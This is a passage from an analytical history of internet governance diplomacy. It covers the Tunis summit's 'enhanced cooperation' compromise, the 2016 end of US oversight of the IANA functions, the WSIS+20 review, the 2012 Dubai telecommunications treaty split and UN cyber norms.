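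The European Union's *Proposal for addition to Chair's paper Sub-Com A internet Governance* (2005) followed two days later. It would have left ICANN its daily work but given governments a say "at the level of principles" over the allocation of internet addresses, the rules of the domain name system and the procedures for changing the root zone file, including the choice of who managed country-code domains. It would also have introduced arbitration under international law. Hendon told the journalist Kieren McCarthy that ICANN's legal status had to move from American to international law.

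Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz think this was a lost "constitutional moment". They stress a clause that would have bound the new arrangement to respect the internet's architecture, including the end-to-end principle, under which the network passes on data unfiltered and unaltered. In their reading, governments would have gained a power and limited it at the same time, much as the framers of the US constitution did. This reading is attractive, but the proposal ran to less than a page and a half and, unlike a constitution, neither defined its principles nor provided a means of enforcing them. Some of the governments that would have taken part were also already filtering the internet at home.

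American delegates rejected the EU's proposal within minutes, telling the meeting that the United States "can't in any way allow any changes" that would cost it overall control, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU deal threatens end to US dominance of internet*. A US diplomatic cable on the meeting, which the news site Scoop published, described the EU as "moving to the extreme".

On 7 November, nine days before the summit opened, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw. They regretted that the EU seemed to want "a new structure of intergovernmental control" and urged it to support the existing arrangements. JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005), which printed extracts, suggested that the letter might have kept the summit from changing anything.

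Hendon later denied this in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation*, recalling that the letter had no effect on the negotiators and that no minister or senior official ever mentioned it to him. He is a good witness to the negotiations themselves, but Rice had written to a minister, and the EU's position did soften before Tunis. By then, he writes, most member states preferred to leave the internet to organisations outside government control, and their ambassadors in Brussels had given the delegation some freedom to compromise. Pressure on national governments could have contributed to that without anyone telling Hendon. Still, the letter added little to what the United States had announced in June and repeated in September, so the Europeans already knew that it would refuse.

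### The bargain in Tunis

Negotiations resumed outside Tunis on Sunday 13 November 2005. About 500 people sat in the committee on internet governance, chaired by the Pakistani ambassador Masood Khan. According to the summit's official record, they had nine proposals from delegations and regional groups on what should happen next. By Monday lunchtime they were stuck on whether a body of governments should take over the American role. Hendon had asked his minister to fly in, and was wondering how to justify the trip to him.

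Hendon thought the only hope was wording that was not associated with any country and that people could interpret differently. He suggested "enhanced cooperation", a phrase he couldn't remember anyone using recently. A British colleague drafted half a page around it and took it to the Americans, who said they could possibly agree. Hendon asked a Uruguayan acquaintance to sound out Brazil, the informal spokesman for the states that wanted intergovernmental control, and got the same answer. A drafting group then added so much to the text that Khan compared it to a Christmas tree and cut it back. The committee agreed late on Tuesday, the night before the summit opened. Hendon remembers Iran being the last to withdraw its objection.

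The agreement, set out in the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), has two main parts. The first created the Internet Governance Forum, which would have "no oversight function" and would not replace any existing organisation. The second recognised a need for enhanced cooperation so that governments could act "on an equal footing" in carrying out their responsibilities in international internet policy, though not in daily technical matters. The UN secretary-general was to start the process towards this cooperation by the end of March 2006.

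The agreed text included language that each side supported. Governments agreed that policy authority was "the sovereign right of States" and that all governments should have an equal role. They also agreed that the existing arrangements had worked well, with the private sector in the lead. In response to the worry about country-code domains, the text said that countries should not take part in decisions about another country's domain. This was a useful principle, but it did not change NTIA's procedure.

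Every side claimed to have won. The European Commission (2006) counted both the forum and enhanced cooperation as European successes. Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz report that American officials assured audiences at home that the forum was powerless. The two scholars also think developing countries accepted the bargain because they cared more about getting help to close the digital divide. If so, they were disappointed, much as they had been with UNESCO's communication programme. The voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund that governments welcomed in Tunis closed in 2009.

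### A promise that nobody could define

The forum first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. Enhanced cooperation made less progress because governments never agreed on whether it required anything new.

One group, including Iran and several large developing countries, stressed the words "on an equal footing". It argued that these words required a separate place for governments to decide policy together, because the forum gave them no special role. The United States and its allies pointed to a different sentence, under which the process would involve all stakeholders and existing organisations would each start their own. On this view, enhanced cooperation was already happening whenever ICANN listened more closely to its advisory committee of governments. ITU (2013) noted that people generally recognised the forum and enhanced cooperation as distinct processes, which supports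 the first group's claim that the two were separate but doesn't show what enhanced cooperation was.

Two working groups under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development tried to settle the matter. The first met in 2013 and 2014, soon after the Dubai telecommunications conference split over related questions, and the second met from 2016 to 2018. Neither could agree on recommendations. BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation a phrase searching for an institution* identifies a practical gap behind the deadlock: no text specified where a state could claim its equal footing or what remedy it had if it did not get it.

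One respondent to the first group's questionnaire, in *WGEC Q2 Responses*, was harsher, arguing mainly that enhanced cooperation was left vague on purpose so that the two sides could "pretend that they had resolved a fundamental problem". Hendon's account largely supports this, though he did not see it as pretence. He hoped that the summit would start a real process of change and that the demand for formal oversight could wait. The respondent also rejected the idea that any improvement in communication counted as enhanced cooperation, because the Tunis text specifically calls for globally applicable policy principles on the internet's critical resources. That seems the better reading, and by that standard governments have not kept the promise.

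### How the contract ended without a treaty

The dispute finally moved because Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began in June 2013 to reveal the scale of American surveillance of the internet. The disclosures made it much harder to present the United States as a neutral caretaker, although they did not show that it had misused the contract, since control of the root zone does not let anyone read email. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose own communications the agency had reportedly intercepted, attacked the surveillance at the UN that September.

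On 7 October 2013 the heads of ICANN and nine other technical organisations, including the Internet Engineering Task Force, met in Uruguay and issued the Montevideo Statement. They warned that surveillance was undermining trust and called for faster globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions, with all stakeholders, "including all governments", on an equal footing. This was a subtle change from Tunis, where the aim was equality among governments. The statement was also awkward for the United States, because the people in whose name it had always defended the existing arrangements were now asking it to give up its role.

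ICANN's chief executive then went to see Rousseff, and Brazil agreed to host the NETmundial conference in São Paulo in April 2014. Governments, companies, engineers and civil society drafted its closing statement together. The statement was non-binding, and Russia, India and Cuba withheld their support.

By the time NETmundial opened, the United States had already acted. On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it would hand over its role if ICANN could organise an acceptable plan. The plan had to have broad support and meet four conditions:

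- It had to support the multistakeholder model.
- It had to keep the domain name system secure and stable.
- It had to satisfy the users of the IANA services.
- It had to keep the internet open.

NTIA also ruled out any plan to replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation. This excluded the main demand of Brazil, China and others in Tunis.

NTIA's report presents the decision as the last step in a plan that dated from 1998. The dates suggest that Snowden's disclosures mattered too. In 2005 NTIA had announced that it would keep its role in the root zone indefinitely, and when it renewed the contract in 2012, it kept the right to extend it to 2019. Less than a year after the disclosures, it decided to give up the role. It probably judged that the contract had become a liability because other states could cite it as a reason to move the whole system to the UN.

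The planning took two years. The three communities that used the IANA services, for names, numbers and technical protocols, each wrote a proposal, and a second group worked out how to hold ICANN to account after US oversight ended. NTIA counted more than 600 meetings and calls and 33,000 emails. The final plan gave ICANN's community seven powers over its board and a stronger independent review, and allowed the users of the services to replace ICANN as the operator if necessary. Governments kept their advisory role. The Indian research group CIS objected that some of the communities had treated the exercise as purely technical and ignored the politics that had caused it. The criticism was fair, but a plan that reopened the political question would have conflicted with NTIA's ban on an intergovernmental successor.

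Much of the remaining opposition was American. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2015) recorded concern in Congress about giving up authority, and NTIA extended the contract by a year to September 2016. Supporters of the transition argued that the government was mostly getting in the way. At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in March 2016, one speaker described a country-code domain that attackers had knocked offline for days while its managers waited for approval to add servers. The speaker blamed American bureaucracy, although NTIA's own figures suggest that its part of the approval process seldom took more than a day. Opponents also said that the government could not give away public property without Congress's approval. Benton's *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* shows that government auditors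 thought it unlikely that the root zone file was public property.

Under the plan in NTIA's *Root Zone Administrator Proposal Related to IANA Functions*, Verisign and ICANN would run the old procedure alongside a copy without NTIA's authorisation, to check that both produced the same file. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. ICANN now sends changes directly to Verisign. Because ICANN remains a Californian corporation under American law, the handover met only half of what Hendon had asked for in 2005.

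NTIA had acted as steward on the president's instructions and through a contract, and no statute required it to, so it could stop by letting the contract run out. No government had to sign or ratify anything. A treaty would have needed the Senate's consent, which it might well have refused.

### The twenty-year review

The summit's bargain came up for review in 2015 and 2025. Most governments had by then accepted the forum, which had inspired more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, but they still disagreed about money and the role of governments.

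CircleID's *WSIS+20* describes how the 2025 talks nearly collapsed. The final round began in New York on 9 December. Within two days, negotiators had bracketed most of the draft's 127 paragraphs to mark them as disputed. The co-chairs, from Albania and Kenya, circulated a new version that would stand if nobody objected, but governments challenged 55 paragraphs and the United States said it could not support the document. Another version failed over the weekend. The president of the General Assembly then wrote a compromise overnight. Meanwhile, a group of leading American technology organisations had urged the State Department to keep supporting the forum. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 17 December.

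In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, ending its dependence on periodic renewal. They asked the secretary-general to propose how to fund it stably, and the UN secretariat estimated that the changes would immediately require about $1.4 million and six posts. Governments also reaffirmed enhanced cooperation and referred to the second working group, but did not say what should happen next.

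The hardest bargaining over the forum concerned a separate track for governments. Russia and some developing countries wanted one with a mandate to negotiate recommendations, which CircleID describes as bringing enhanced cooperation in by the back door. Western governments feared that it would turn the forum into an ordinary intergovernmental body. Governments again compromised on wording that each side can read in its own way, which asks the forum to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) notes that only practice will show whether this adds anything to what the forum already does.

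Many delegations put objections on the record, as the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) shows:

| Delegation | Main objections |
|---|---|
| United States | Any suggestion of international governance of the internet; references to the UN's new AI panel, disinformation, climate and gender |
| Group of 77 and China | Weakened wording on the dialogue among governments; too little on finance; no mention of "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that richer states should do more |
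| Iran | Enhanced cooperation still undefined, with the forum treated as a substitute for it; the human rights section |
| Russia | A larger role for the UN human rights office; the concept of "information integrity" |
| India | Too little on finance and on the primary role of states; a disorganised process |
| Argentina | References to gender and disinformation; limits on national sovereignty |

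The objections did not exactly follow the old blocs. India shared the Group of 77's regrets but welcomed the permanent forum and supported its multistakeholder approach. Argentina, also a member of the Group of 77, sounded closer to the United States. The United States still supported the multistakeholder model, but it had become one of the least predictable participants in a process it had helped shape for twenty years.

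*WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (Rosas, 2025) called the outcome "a significant victory" for the multistakeholder model. Rosas wrote it for the Internet Society, which promotes the open internet and helps to fund the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). In support of that view, CircleID reports that the text mentions stakeholders or the multistakeholder approach 51 times, compared with 22 in Tunis. But it also reports that governments excluded everyone else from the final negotiations, even as silent observers. The count therefore shows that this vocabulary has become acceptable, but it is weak evidence of who makes the decisions.

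### Did the summit fail?

Governments adopted texts by consensus in Geneva, in Tunis and at both reviews, although the talks nearly failed in 2005 and again in 2025.

They also avoided a walkout like the United States' departure from UNESCO. The United States was the one government that could have wrecked the Tunis agreement, and it accepted it. This was a real success, but an easy one, since the agreement required the United States to give up nothing. By 2025 even asking for no concessions was barely enough to secure American acceptance. The American delegation let the text pass and then dissociated itself from everything in it that conflicted with its positions.

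The summit's texts had mixed results. The forum has lasted and probably would not have come about without the summit. The summit failed on enhanced cooperation, which has produced no institution and no agreed principles in twenty years. It is harder to say how far the summit contributed to the end of the American contract. It kept the complaint about the American role under discussion, and the wording of the Montevideo Statement shows that ICANN and the engineers were aware of it. Yet pressure from other governments in 2005 made the United States more determined to keep its role, and it gave way only when the organisations that ran the system asked for change and it could rule out successors it did not want. States that mainly wanted the American role to end had to wait eleven years. For those that wanted governments to take over the role, the question has been postponed, and the next review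 is due in 2035.

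## The 2012 telecommunications treaty conference in Dubai

Seven years after Tunis, while ICANN's contract with the US government was still in force, governments took the same argument to a treaty conference. The World Conference on International Telecommunications met in Dubai from 3 to 14 December 2012 to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), the 1988 treaty on how telephone companies in different countries connect their networks and pay each other. Delegations submitted 1,275 proposals. Many concerned ordinary telephone business, but a few would have extended the treaty to the internet. The conference split over what remained of those few and over one sentence that African states added on the last full evening.

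### What the 1988 rules did, and who missed the money

When governments wrote the ITRs, most international carriers were state-owned or licensed monopolies and most of their traffic was voice. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment maker Cisco, explain that under the treaty the carriers at the two ends of a route agreed on a price per minute, called the accounting rate, and split it. The caller's carrier billed the customer and owed the other carrier its share.

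Suppose the rate was $1 a minute, split equally. If callers in a rich country made 10 million minutes of calls to a poor one and received 4 million in return, the rich country's carrier owed $5 million and the poor country's carrier owed $2 million. The rich country's carrier settled the account with a single payment of $3 million. Rich countries usually made more calls to poor ones than they received from them, and the rates were often far above cost, so the system in effect gave poor countries a subsidy in hard currency.

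The subsidy then shrank. In 1997 the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, opted out of the accounting rate system, and many countries followed. Callers switched to internet services, and carriers began routing calls through third countries with lower rates. *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 12* (2012), the ITU's transcript of one of the last sessions, records a delegate from the United Arab Emirates saying that carriers now stood between their customers and online service providers, and needed "reasonable compensation" for carrying the growing traffic.

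Other complaints concerned high roaming bills and fraud, such as the use of unassigned telephone numbers. Some remedies had a second purpose. Requiring carriers to pass on the caller's number helps catch fraudsters, but according to Pepper and Sharp, some countries also wanted this rule so they could restrict internet calls.

The United States and its allies had less reason to complain about the 1988 treaty. It let carriers make "special arrangements" outside its rules, and the international internet had grown on physical links provided under those arrangements. As in Tunis, these countries did not need a new agreement.

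### The contested proposals

The plan that most worried internet companies came from the European Telecommunications Network Operators' Association (ETNO), a group of carriers that wanted to apply the payment model for telephone calls to the internet. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* describes "sender-party-network-pays" as a system in which a company that put content on the web would pay overseas internet providers to deliver it. The analogy with telephones is weak because a person who watches a video has asked for it, and the "sender" is only responding to that request.

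ETNO's plan hardly came up in Dubai, according to the RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. Arab and African states proposed a milder version, in articles on commercial agreements between carriers and providers of online applications. Negotiators turned these articles into a non-binding resolution and replaced "application providers" with the vaguer "providers of international services".

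African governments also wanted detailed rules on invoices and on the fees for completing calls, to help their carriers negotiate with larger foreign ones. The ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 10* (2012) records that delegates from Côte d'Ivoire, Burkina Faso and Senegal were surprised to learn that a drafting group had passed their proposals to an ITU study group. The chair of that group, Robert Horton, offered to hold another meeting the same night, but the final treaty left the rules out. This was among the most practical demands poor countries made in Dubai, and it received far less attention than the arguments about the internet.

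Russia sought the most far-reaching changes. On the second day it proposed what Intellectual Property Watch's *World Conference on International Telecom Kicks Off in Political Style* (2012) called a new "internet chapter". Proposals before the conference would have defined the internet in the treaty and recognised each state's right to regulate its "national segment". At the end of the first week Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Bahrain, Iraq, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates announced a joint text giving states the right to manage internet names, numbers and addresses. The text would have given governments, by treaty, much of the authority they had failed to get in Tunis. The sponsors soon withdrew it.

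Two shorter articles remained in the treaty, one on network security and one on spam. Several African countries said spam used up a large share of their expensive international bandwidth. Western delegations answered that nobody can identify spam without looking at content, so the spam article could give governments an excuse to filter email. Both problems were real. Pepper and Sharp add that many supporters of the article did not know the usual technical methods of limiting spam, which suggests training would have helped them more than a treaty.

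### The internet resolution

By the evening of Wednesday 12 December, the delegates were going through the draft line by line and had stalled over the word "security". Poland found it too broad. Australia suggested adding "infrastructure" to clarify that the article concerned equipment, and the United States said it would have preferred "resilience and robustness". Germany wanted to delete "harmonious", fearing that somebody might connect the harmonious development of services with control of content.

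The conference chair, Mohamed Nasser Al Ghanim, head of the Emirati telecommunications regulator, replied that the Europeans had already accepted this wording in a small group. The Europeans said they had thought the text was still open because it was in brackets. The Emirati delegate then warned that if the Europeans reopened the compromise, the Arab states would bring back everything they had given up, including control of naming and addressing. Russia complained that it and its neighbours had already cut eight proposals on security to one short paragraph.

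As part of the compromise, negotiators agreed to keep the word "internet" out of the treaty and put it in a non-binding resolution, according to EDRi's *WCIT* (2012), an account from a network of European digital rights groups. At about 1:30 a.m., Al Ghanim asked for a "sense of the room", and delegates raised their nameplates. He then declared that the conference had adopted the resolution. *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution* (Ermert, 2012) reported that the United States and European countries had spoken against it just before, and that New Zealand, Sweden and Spain recorded reservations.

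When the session resumed, New Zealand asked whether there had been a vote. Al Ghanim said there had not, but that he had gauged "the temperature of the room" and found a large majority in favour. New Zealand still asked the conference to record its vote against the resolution. The Dutch delegate said that officials had repeatedly promised to work by consensus and that adopting a text over so many objections was not consensus. Al Ghanim replied that one group kept abandoning agreed compromises.

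EDRi later learned that ITU chairs commonly "take the temperature" to see how far delegates are from agreement, which makes a deliberate trick less likely. But the chair in Dubai used the practice to adopt a text without consensus, when it is usually meant to help reach one.

The resolution, in the ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), invites states to explain their positions on internet policy at ITU meetings and tells the secretary-general to continue playing "an active and constructive role". It repeats the Tunis summit's statement that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance, and cites the paragraph of the Tunis Agenda that reserves policy authority for states. Several countries asked to include the paragraph saying that existing arrangements had worked well, but it was left out, so the resolution kept only one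 half of the Tunis compromise.

### The vote on access

On Thursday evening Al Ghanim presented the treaty as a package and said delegates had agreed on more than 95% of it. The ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 14* (2012), a rough transcript of the session, suggests he was close to success. Argentina listed sixteen Latin American and Caribbean states that supported the package. Turkey said it was ready to sign. Iran, speaking for Asian and Pacific states, proposed a clearer sentence excluding content from the treaty, and nobody objected.

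Tanzania then made the last attempt to put internet names into the treaty. On behalf of the African states, it asked to add "naming, addressing and identification" to an article on telephone numbers. Canada refused, Mexico said it would have to consult its capital, and Tanzania withdrew the request to applause.

The next African request went differently. The preamble already contained a sentence, first suggested by Poland, committing states to apply the treaty in line with their human rights obligations. Nigeria proposed adding that they also recognised every member state's right of access to international telecommunication networks and services.

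Pepper and Sharp trace the idea to a proposal from Sudan and Cuba on access to websites. Both countries were under American sanctions, and companies that complied cut off some online services there. A few weeks earlier, according to an ITU press release, an ITU standards assembly had revised a resolution urging states not to block each other's access to public internet sites. In Dubai, Sudan's delegate cited that resolution and said his country was suffering.

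Most of the debate was about the nature of human rights. The United States, Sweden, Britain and Switzerland said that these rights belong to individuals, not states. China said they belong to both. Botswana argued more practically that a government without access to international networks cannot provide online education or health services to its citizens. Togo's delegate asked what purpose the treaty served if it did not recognise a right to such access, and suggested that opponents write their denial of it into the text.

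Hamadoun Touré, the ITU's secretary-general, advised Al Ghanim to keep his original wording and asked both the Americans and the Africans to drop their additions. Costa Rica and Lebanon had suggested a separate paragraph, which would at least stop the text from presenting access as a human right. Al Ghanim tried this too, but Canada still objected, and he said he would leave the text as it was.

Iran then moved to close the debate and put the African proposal to a vote. Brazil stopped the count to ask what delegates were voting on. Delegates then voted 93 to none, with 16 abstentions, to close the debate, and adopted the separate paragraph by 77 votes to 33. Al Ghanim announced that the conference had adopted the treaty as amended.

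The American delegation immediately said, "with a heavy heart and a sense of missed opportunities", that it could not sign. Britain said it would not sign a bad agreement. Canada, Denmark and the Czech Republic also refused, while Sweden, Kenya, New Zealand and Costa Rica said they needed to consult at home. South Africa, speaking for the African group, replied that developing countries had played no part in the 1988 treaty and had finally been given a say.

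Pepper and Sharp think the access clause did more than any other dispute to split the conference, because it came so late that delegations had no time to consult their governments. The clause probably explains the size of the split better than it explains the American refusal. In their statement, the Americans objected to the provisions on spam and internet governance, which were in the package before the vote, and did not mention the clause. Ermert had reported earlier that for the Americans and Europeans, even a slight implication for the internet would be reason not to sign.

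Other states might have signed. Chile and Peru were on Argentina's list of supporters at the start of the evening, but neither signed the next day. Portugal had said that morning, on behalf of Europe, that it wanted to be "part of the solution". The British delegate said he had been prepared to accept a resolution on the internet if the treaty itself was acceptable.

### Did the treaty reach the internet?

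The final text is the best evidence for judging the warnings that the UN was about to take over the internet, and very little of what the West feared remained in it.

| Proposal | What the final text contains |
|---|---|
| Define the internet and let states regulate a "national segment" | Nothing in the treaty; a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role |
| State control of internet names and addresses | A rule on the misuse of telephone numbers only |
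| Payment by senders of internet content | Nothing in the treaty; a resolution asking for a study of traffic charges |
| Information security | States "endeavour" to keep networks secure and robust |
| Spam | States "should endeavour" to limit unsolicited bulk messages |
| Access to foreign websites | A right of states to access telecommunication services, in the preamble |
| State control over the routes that traffic takes | Carriers choose routes by mutual agreement |

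None of the treaty's articles contains the word "internet". Under the first article, the regulations "do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications". The treaty recognises commercial agreements between carriers as an alternative to accounting rates and keeps the special arrangements that had allowed the internet to grow.

Still, a government that wanted to apply the treaty to the internet could interpret it that way. The definition of telecommunication, carried over from the 1988 text, covers any transmission of signs, sounds or data by wire, radio or optical systems. The treaty applies to "authorized operating agencies", a new term for companies that a state has authorised or recognised to offer international telecommunications to the public. A state that licenses internet providers as telecommunications companies could therefore apply the treaty to them. Russia took this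 position when it signed, declaring that it regarded the internet as a new global telecommunication infrastructure and reserving the right to make public policy for it, including international policy.

The spam article was the worst drafted. Pepper and Sharp point out that it makes no exception for tsunami warnings, which are also unsolicited bulk messages, and that it is hard to reconcile with the treaty's exclusion of content. But it only calls for governments to try to prevent spam. States that wanted to filter email could already do so under their own laws, so the most they gained was a UN text to cite. Global Voices Advox, which reports on online rights, thought this was the main danger, and added that most signatories probably did not sign in order to control the internet.

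The access clause is no stronger. It does not say who has to provide access or what happens if they refuse, although EDRi noted an argument that it could force companies to serve countries they would rather avoid. Sudan and Cuba could cite the clause against sanctions but could not use it to lift them.

American negotiators had won on almost every article by the time they refused to sign, and a treaty this weak would have done them little harm. Their refusal makes more sense as a response to the direction of the talks. By accepting even mild language on spam and security, they would have conceded that the ITU was a proper place to discuss those subjects, and other states could have asked for more at the next conference.

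### Who signed and who broke ranks

The ITU's *The following Member States have signed the WCIT-12 Final Acts* lists 89 countries. Ermert put the number of delegations entitled to sign at 144, which leaves 55 that did not. The signatories were unevenly spread across the ITU's regions: 38 were from Africa, 26 from Asia and Australasia, 18 from the Americas, and 6 from eastern Europe and northern Asia. Turkey was the only signatory from the western European region, and no member of the European Union signed.

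Wealth only partly explained which countries signed. Most African countries did, but Kenya did not, saying that it had consulted companies and civil society before the conference and had not achieved what they wanted. Costa Rica also declined, citing its defence of a free internet and its worry that some provisions exceeded the treaty's proper scope. Colombia and the Philippines did not sign either. Armenia joined a declaration with Russia and four other former Soviet republics but did not sign the treaty.

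India is the strangest case. On the last evening, before the vote, its delegate praised the chair and congratulated him on a historic conference. India then filed a formal declaration reserving the right to protect its interests, but did not sign the treaty. It gave no reason on the floor, so its refusal is weak evidence that it had adopted the American view of internet governance.

Early reports mistook polite regrets for refusals to sign. LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012) counted Egypt and Qatar among the countries that had warned they would not sign. According to the transcript, both praised multistakeholder governance, but neither said it would refuse, and both signed the next day. Mexico and Uruguay signed subject to confirmation at home.

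Only 33 delegations voted against the access clause, but 55 did not sign the treaty. At least 22 of those 55 therefore abstained, supported the clause or did not vote, and without a roll call nobody can tell which of these each one did.

Touré stressed that the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without a connection. CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints, More Work to Be Done* (2012) observed that the countries that refused to sign still dominated internet traffic. A majority of people gives a treaty some legitimacy, but rules for networks also need the support of the countries with most of the traffic and the largest companies.

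### The ITU's conduct

In the ITU's defence, its members, not the organisation itself, wrote the controversial proposals, and the conference had to consider them. The ITU broadcast the plenary sessions with live captions, which is why there is such a detailed record of the last two nights. Touré also tried to prevent the addition that led to the vote. The ITU's closing press release, *New global telecoms treaty agreed in Dubai* (2012), called the event one of the most open treaty conferences ever held.

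The conference was more open to public observation than to public influence. The public consultation website received 31 submissions. The RIPE NCC, whose staff attended, reported that much of the serious negotiation took place in closed meetings among governments, and called the ITU's claim to be a multistakeholder organisation "hollow". Most treaty conferences work this way, so the complaint is mainly about the ITU's claim to be different.

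The press release also overstated the result. It said the treaty asserted everyone's right to freedom of expression over communication networks, but the treaty contains one general sentence on human rights obligations and does not mention expression. It also said another resolution would create a single worldwide emergency number, but the resolution asks a study group to "continue exploring the option".

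The most serious criticism concerns Touré's promises to governments that the conference would not deal with the internet and would decide by consensus. Canada's delegate said on the last evening that both promises had encouraged his government and that neither had held. CircleID (2012) quotes Touré insisting even afterwards that there were "no provisions on the internet", which was accurate about the treaty's articles but evasive about the resolution attached to them.

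Hamadoun Touré, the ITU's secretary-general, had promised that the conference would not take up the internet and would decide by consensus, but he had no power to keep either promise. Any member could submit a proposal on the internet, and the conference rules let any member call for a vote. A more cautious secretary-general would have said so beforehand. His promise of consensus led the minority to expect a veto that the rules did not give them, so an ordinary majority vote looked like a breach of faith.

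### Two treaties, and no agreement on a third

Two versions of the treaty were in force from 2015, so a carrier in a signatory state could face one set of rules with its neighbours and another with the United States or Germany. Fierce Wireless expected confusion, especially in Asia, where some states had signed and others nearby had refused. But carriers already did much of their business under private contracts, which both versions allow.

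Pepper and Sharp predicted that some of the states that refused to sign would join within a few years. Access Now's *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (February 2013) still counted 89 signatories and 55 states that had not signed. It is unclear how many joined later, but the United States and the other large Western states did not.

There is no good evidence that the treaty changed internet traffic or the price of calls. EDRi had doubted that it would make any practical difference, and there is little in the wording to suggest that it would. On roaming, for example, the treaty requires states only to try to promote competition and to "foster measures" to ensure clear prices. The best-known cut in roaming charges came from the European Union, none of whose members had signed in Dubai. In 2017 it abolished most of the charges for travel between its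 members through its own legislation.

The internet resolution did not lead to the takeover its critics had predicted either. One of them, Jerry Brito of George Mason University, had called it a "trojan horse" for later ITU rules. At their 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU members kept changes to the internet resolutions to "the absolute minimum", according to ICANN, and rejected language that would have given the ITU a say over some domain names. ICANN was not neutral, but it would have had good reason to protest if it had lost. Members also rejected proposals to open an ITU working group on the internet to outsiders, so neither side made much progress.

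The delegates in Dubai had also asked the ITU to consider revising the ITRs at regular intervals, for example every eight years. An eight-year interval would have meant another conference in 2020, but none took place. Instead the ITU set up an expert group to review the treaty. At its fourth meeting, in April 2018, the group received the ITU's *List of countries parties to the revised ITRs (Dubai, 2012)* (2018). Some members wanted a new revision to end the confusion of having two versions. Others replied that the confusion had caused no real trouble and that competitive markets hardly needed the ITRs. The group could not agree on a revision, and neither could a second one that worked from 2019 to 2022.

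## United Nations talks on cyber security and cybercrime, 1998 to 2026

The states that split in Dubai were also negotiating at the UN General Assembly, where they agreed more often. Talks in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, covered what governments may do to each other's computers, while separate talks under its Third Committee, which handles human rights and crime, covered cybercrime. Russia pushed for a binding treaty in both. By the end of 2026, the cybercrime talks had produced a treaty that left out most of what Russia had asked for, and the security talks had produced a permanent forum but no treaty.

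### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia submitted a resolution on information security to the First Committee in 1998. Tikk, in *Cyber arms control and resilience*, attributes this to worry about American doctrines of information warfare and the rapid spread of the technology. Russia later circulated treaty proposals and codes of conduct, some jointly with China.

Most states opposed a treaty, and *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) lists their arguments. They argued that international law already applied, that technology moved too fast for treaty-making, and that nobody could classify software as a weapon when the same software could serve peaceful and hostile ends. They also expected Russia and China to break any treaty they signed. But a state that would break a treaty would also break the voluntary rules that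 Western governments preferred, so this objection applies to those rules too. Painter used to be the US State Department's chief cyber diplomat, so the article is a better guide to Western reasoning than to Russian motives.

The UN handed the subject to small groups of government experts, who could report only by consensus. The first group met in 2004 and ended in deadlock. During the second, the United States joined Russia in proposing voluntary norms and confidence-building measures, such as lists of officials to call during an incident. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, counts consensus reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. The 2013 group accepted that international law applies to cyberspace. The 2015 group, with experts from 20 states including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms:

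1. Cooperate to make information technology more stable and secure.
2. After an incident, weigh all the relevant information, including how hard it is to identify the attacker.
3. Do not knowingly let others use your territory for internationally wrongful acts online.
4. Exchange information and help prosecute terrorist and criminal uses of the technology.
5. Respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression.
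6. Do not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure.
7. Protect your own critical infrastructure.
8. Respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack.
9. Keep supply chains secure and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools.
10. Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly.
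11. Do not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use your own to attack others.

Most of these norms concern cooperation between states or good domestic practice, and only those on territory, critical infrastructure and emergency teams restrict what a state may do to others.

### Did the norms change conduct?

In December 2015 the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the experts' report. The same month, hackers broke into the systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over this and other attacks. Russia denies involvement, and none of the six has stood trial.

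If the charges are right, Russia broke the norm on critical infrastructure within months of helping to write it. The norm covers only damage that breaches international law, so it permits lawful attacks in wartime. But Russia could not easily claim that exception, because in 2015 it denied that its forces were fighting in Ukraine.

The norms may still have restrained governments in other cases, which would be hard to detect because a decision not to attack leaves no public record. But this breach shows how few consequences there were for breaking them. The 2015 report provided for no penalties, no body to decide who was responsible, and no inspectors like those used under some arms-control treaties. Ukraine and its allies could cite the norm to explain why the attack was wrong, but any punishment had to come from their own sanctions and courts.

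### What the 2017 expert group could not agree on

Experts from 25 states met four times between August 2016 and June 2017 but failed to agree on a report. They disagreed mainly about what a state may lawfully do when another state attacks it online.

The American expert, Markoff, had asked for clear statements on three areas of law (*Explanation of Position*, 2017). The law of self-defence governs when a victim state may use force. International humanitarian law limits how armies fight. The law of state responsibility covers wrongful acts and countermeasures, which are normally illegal steps that a victim state may take to make the other state stop.

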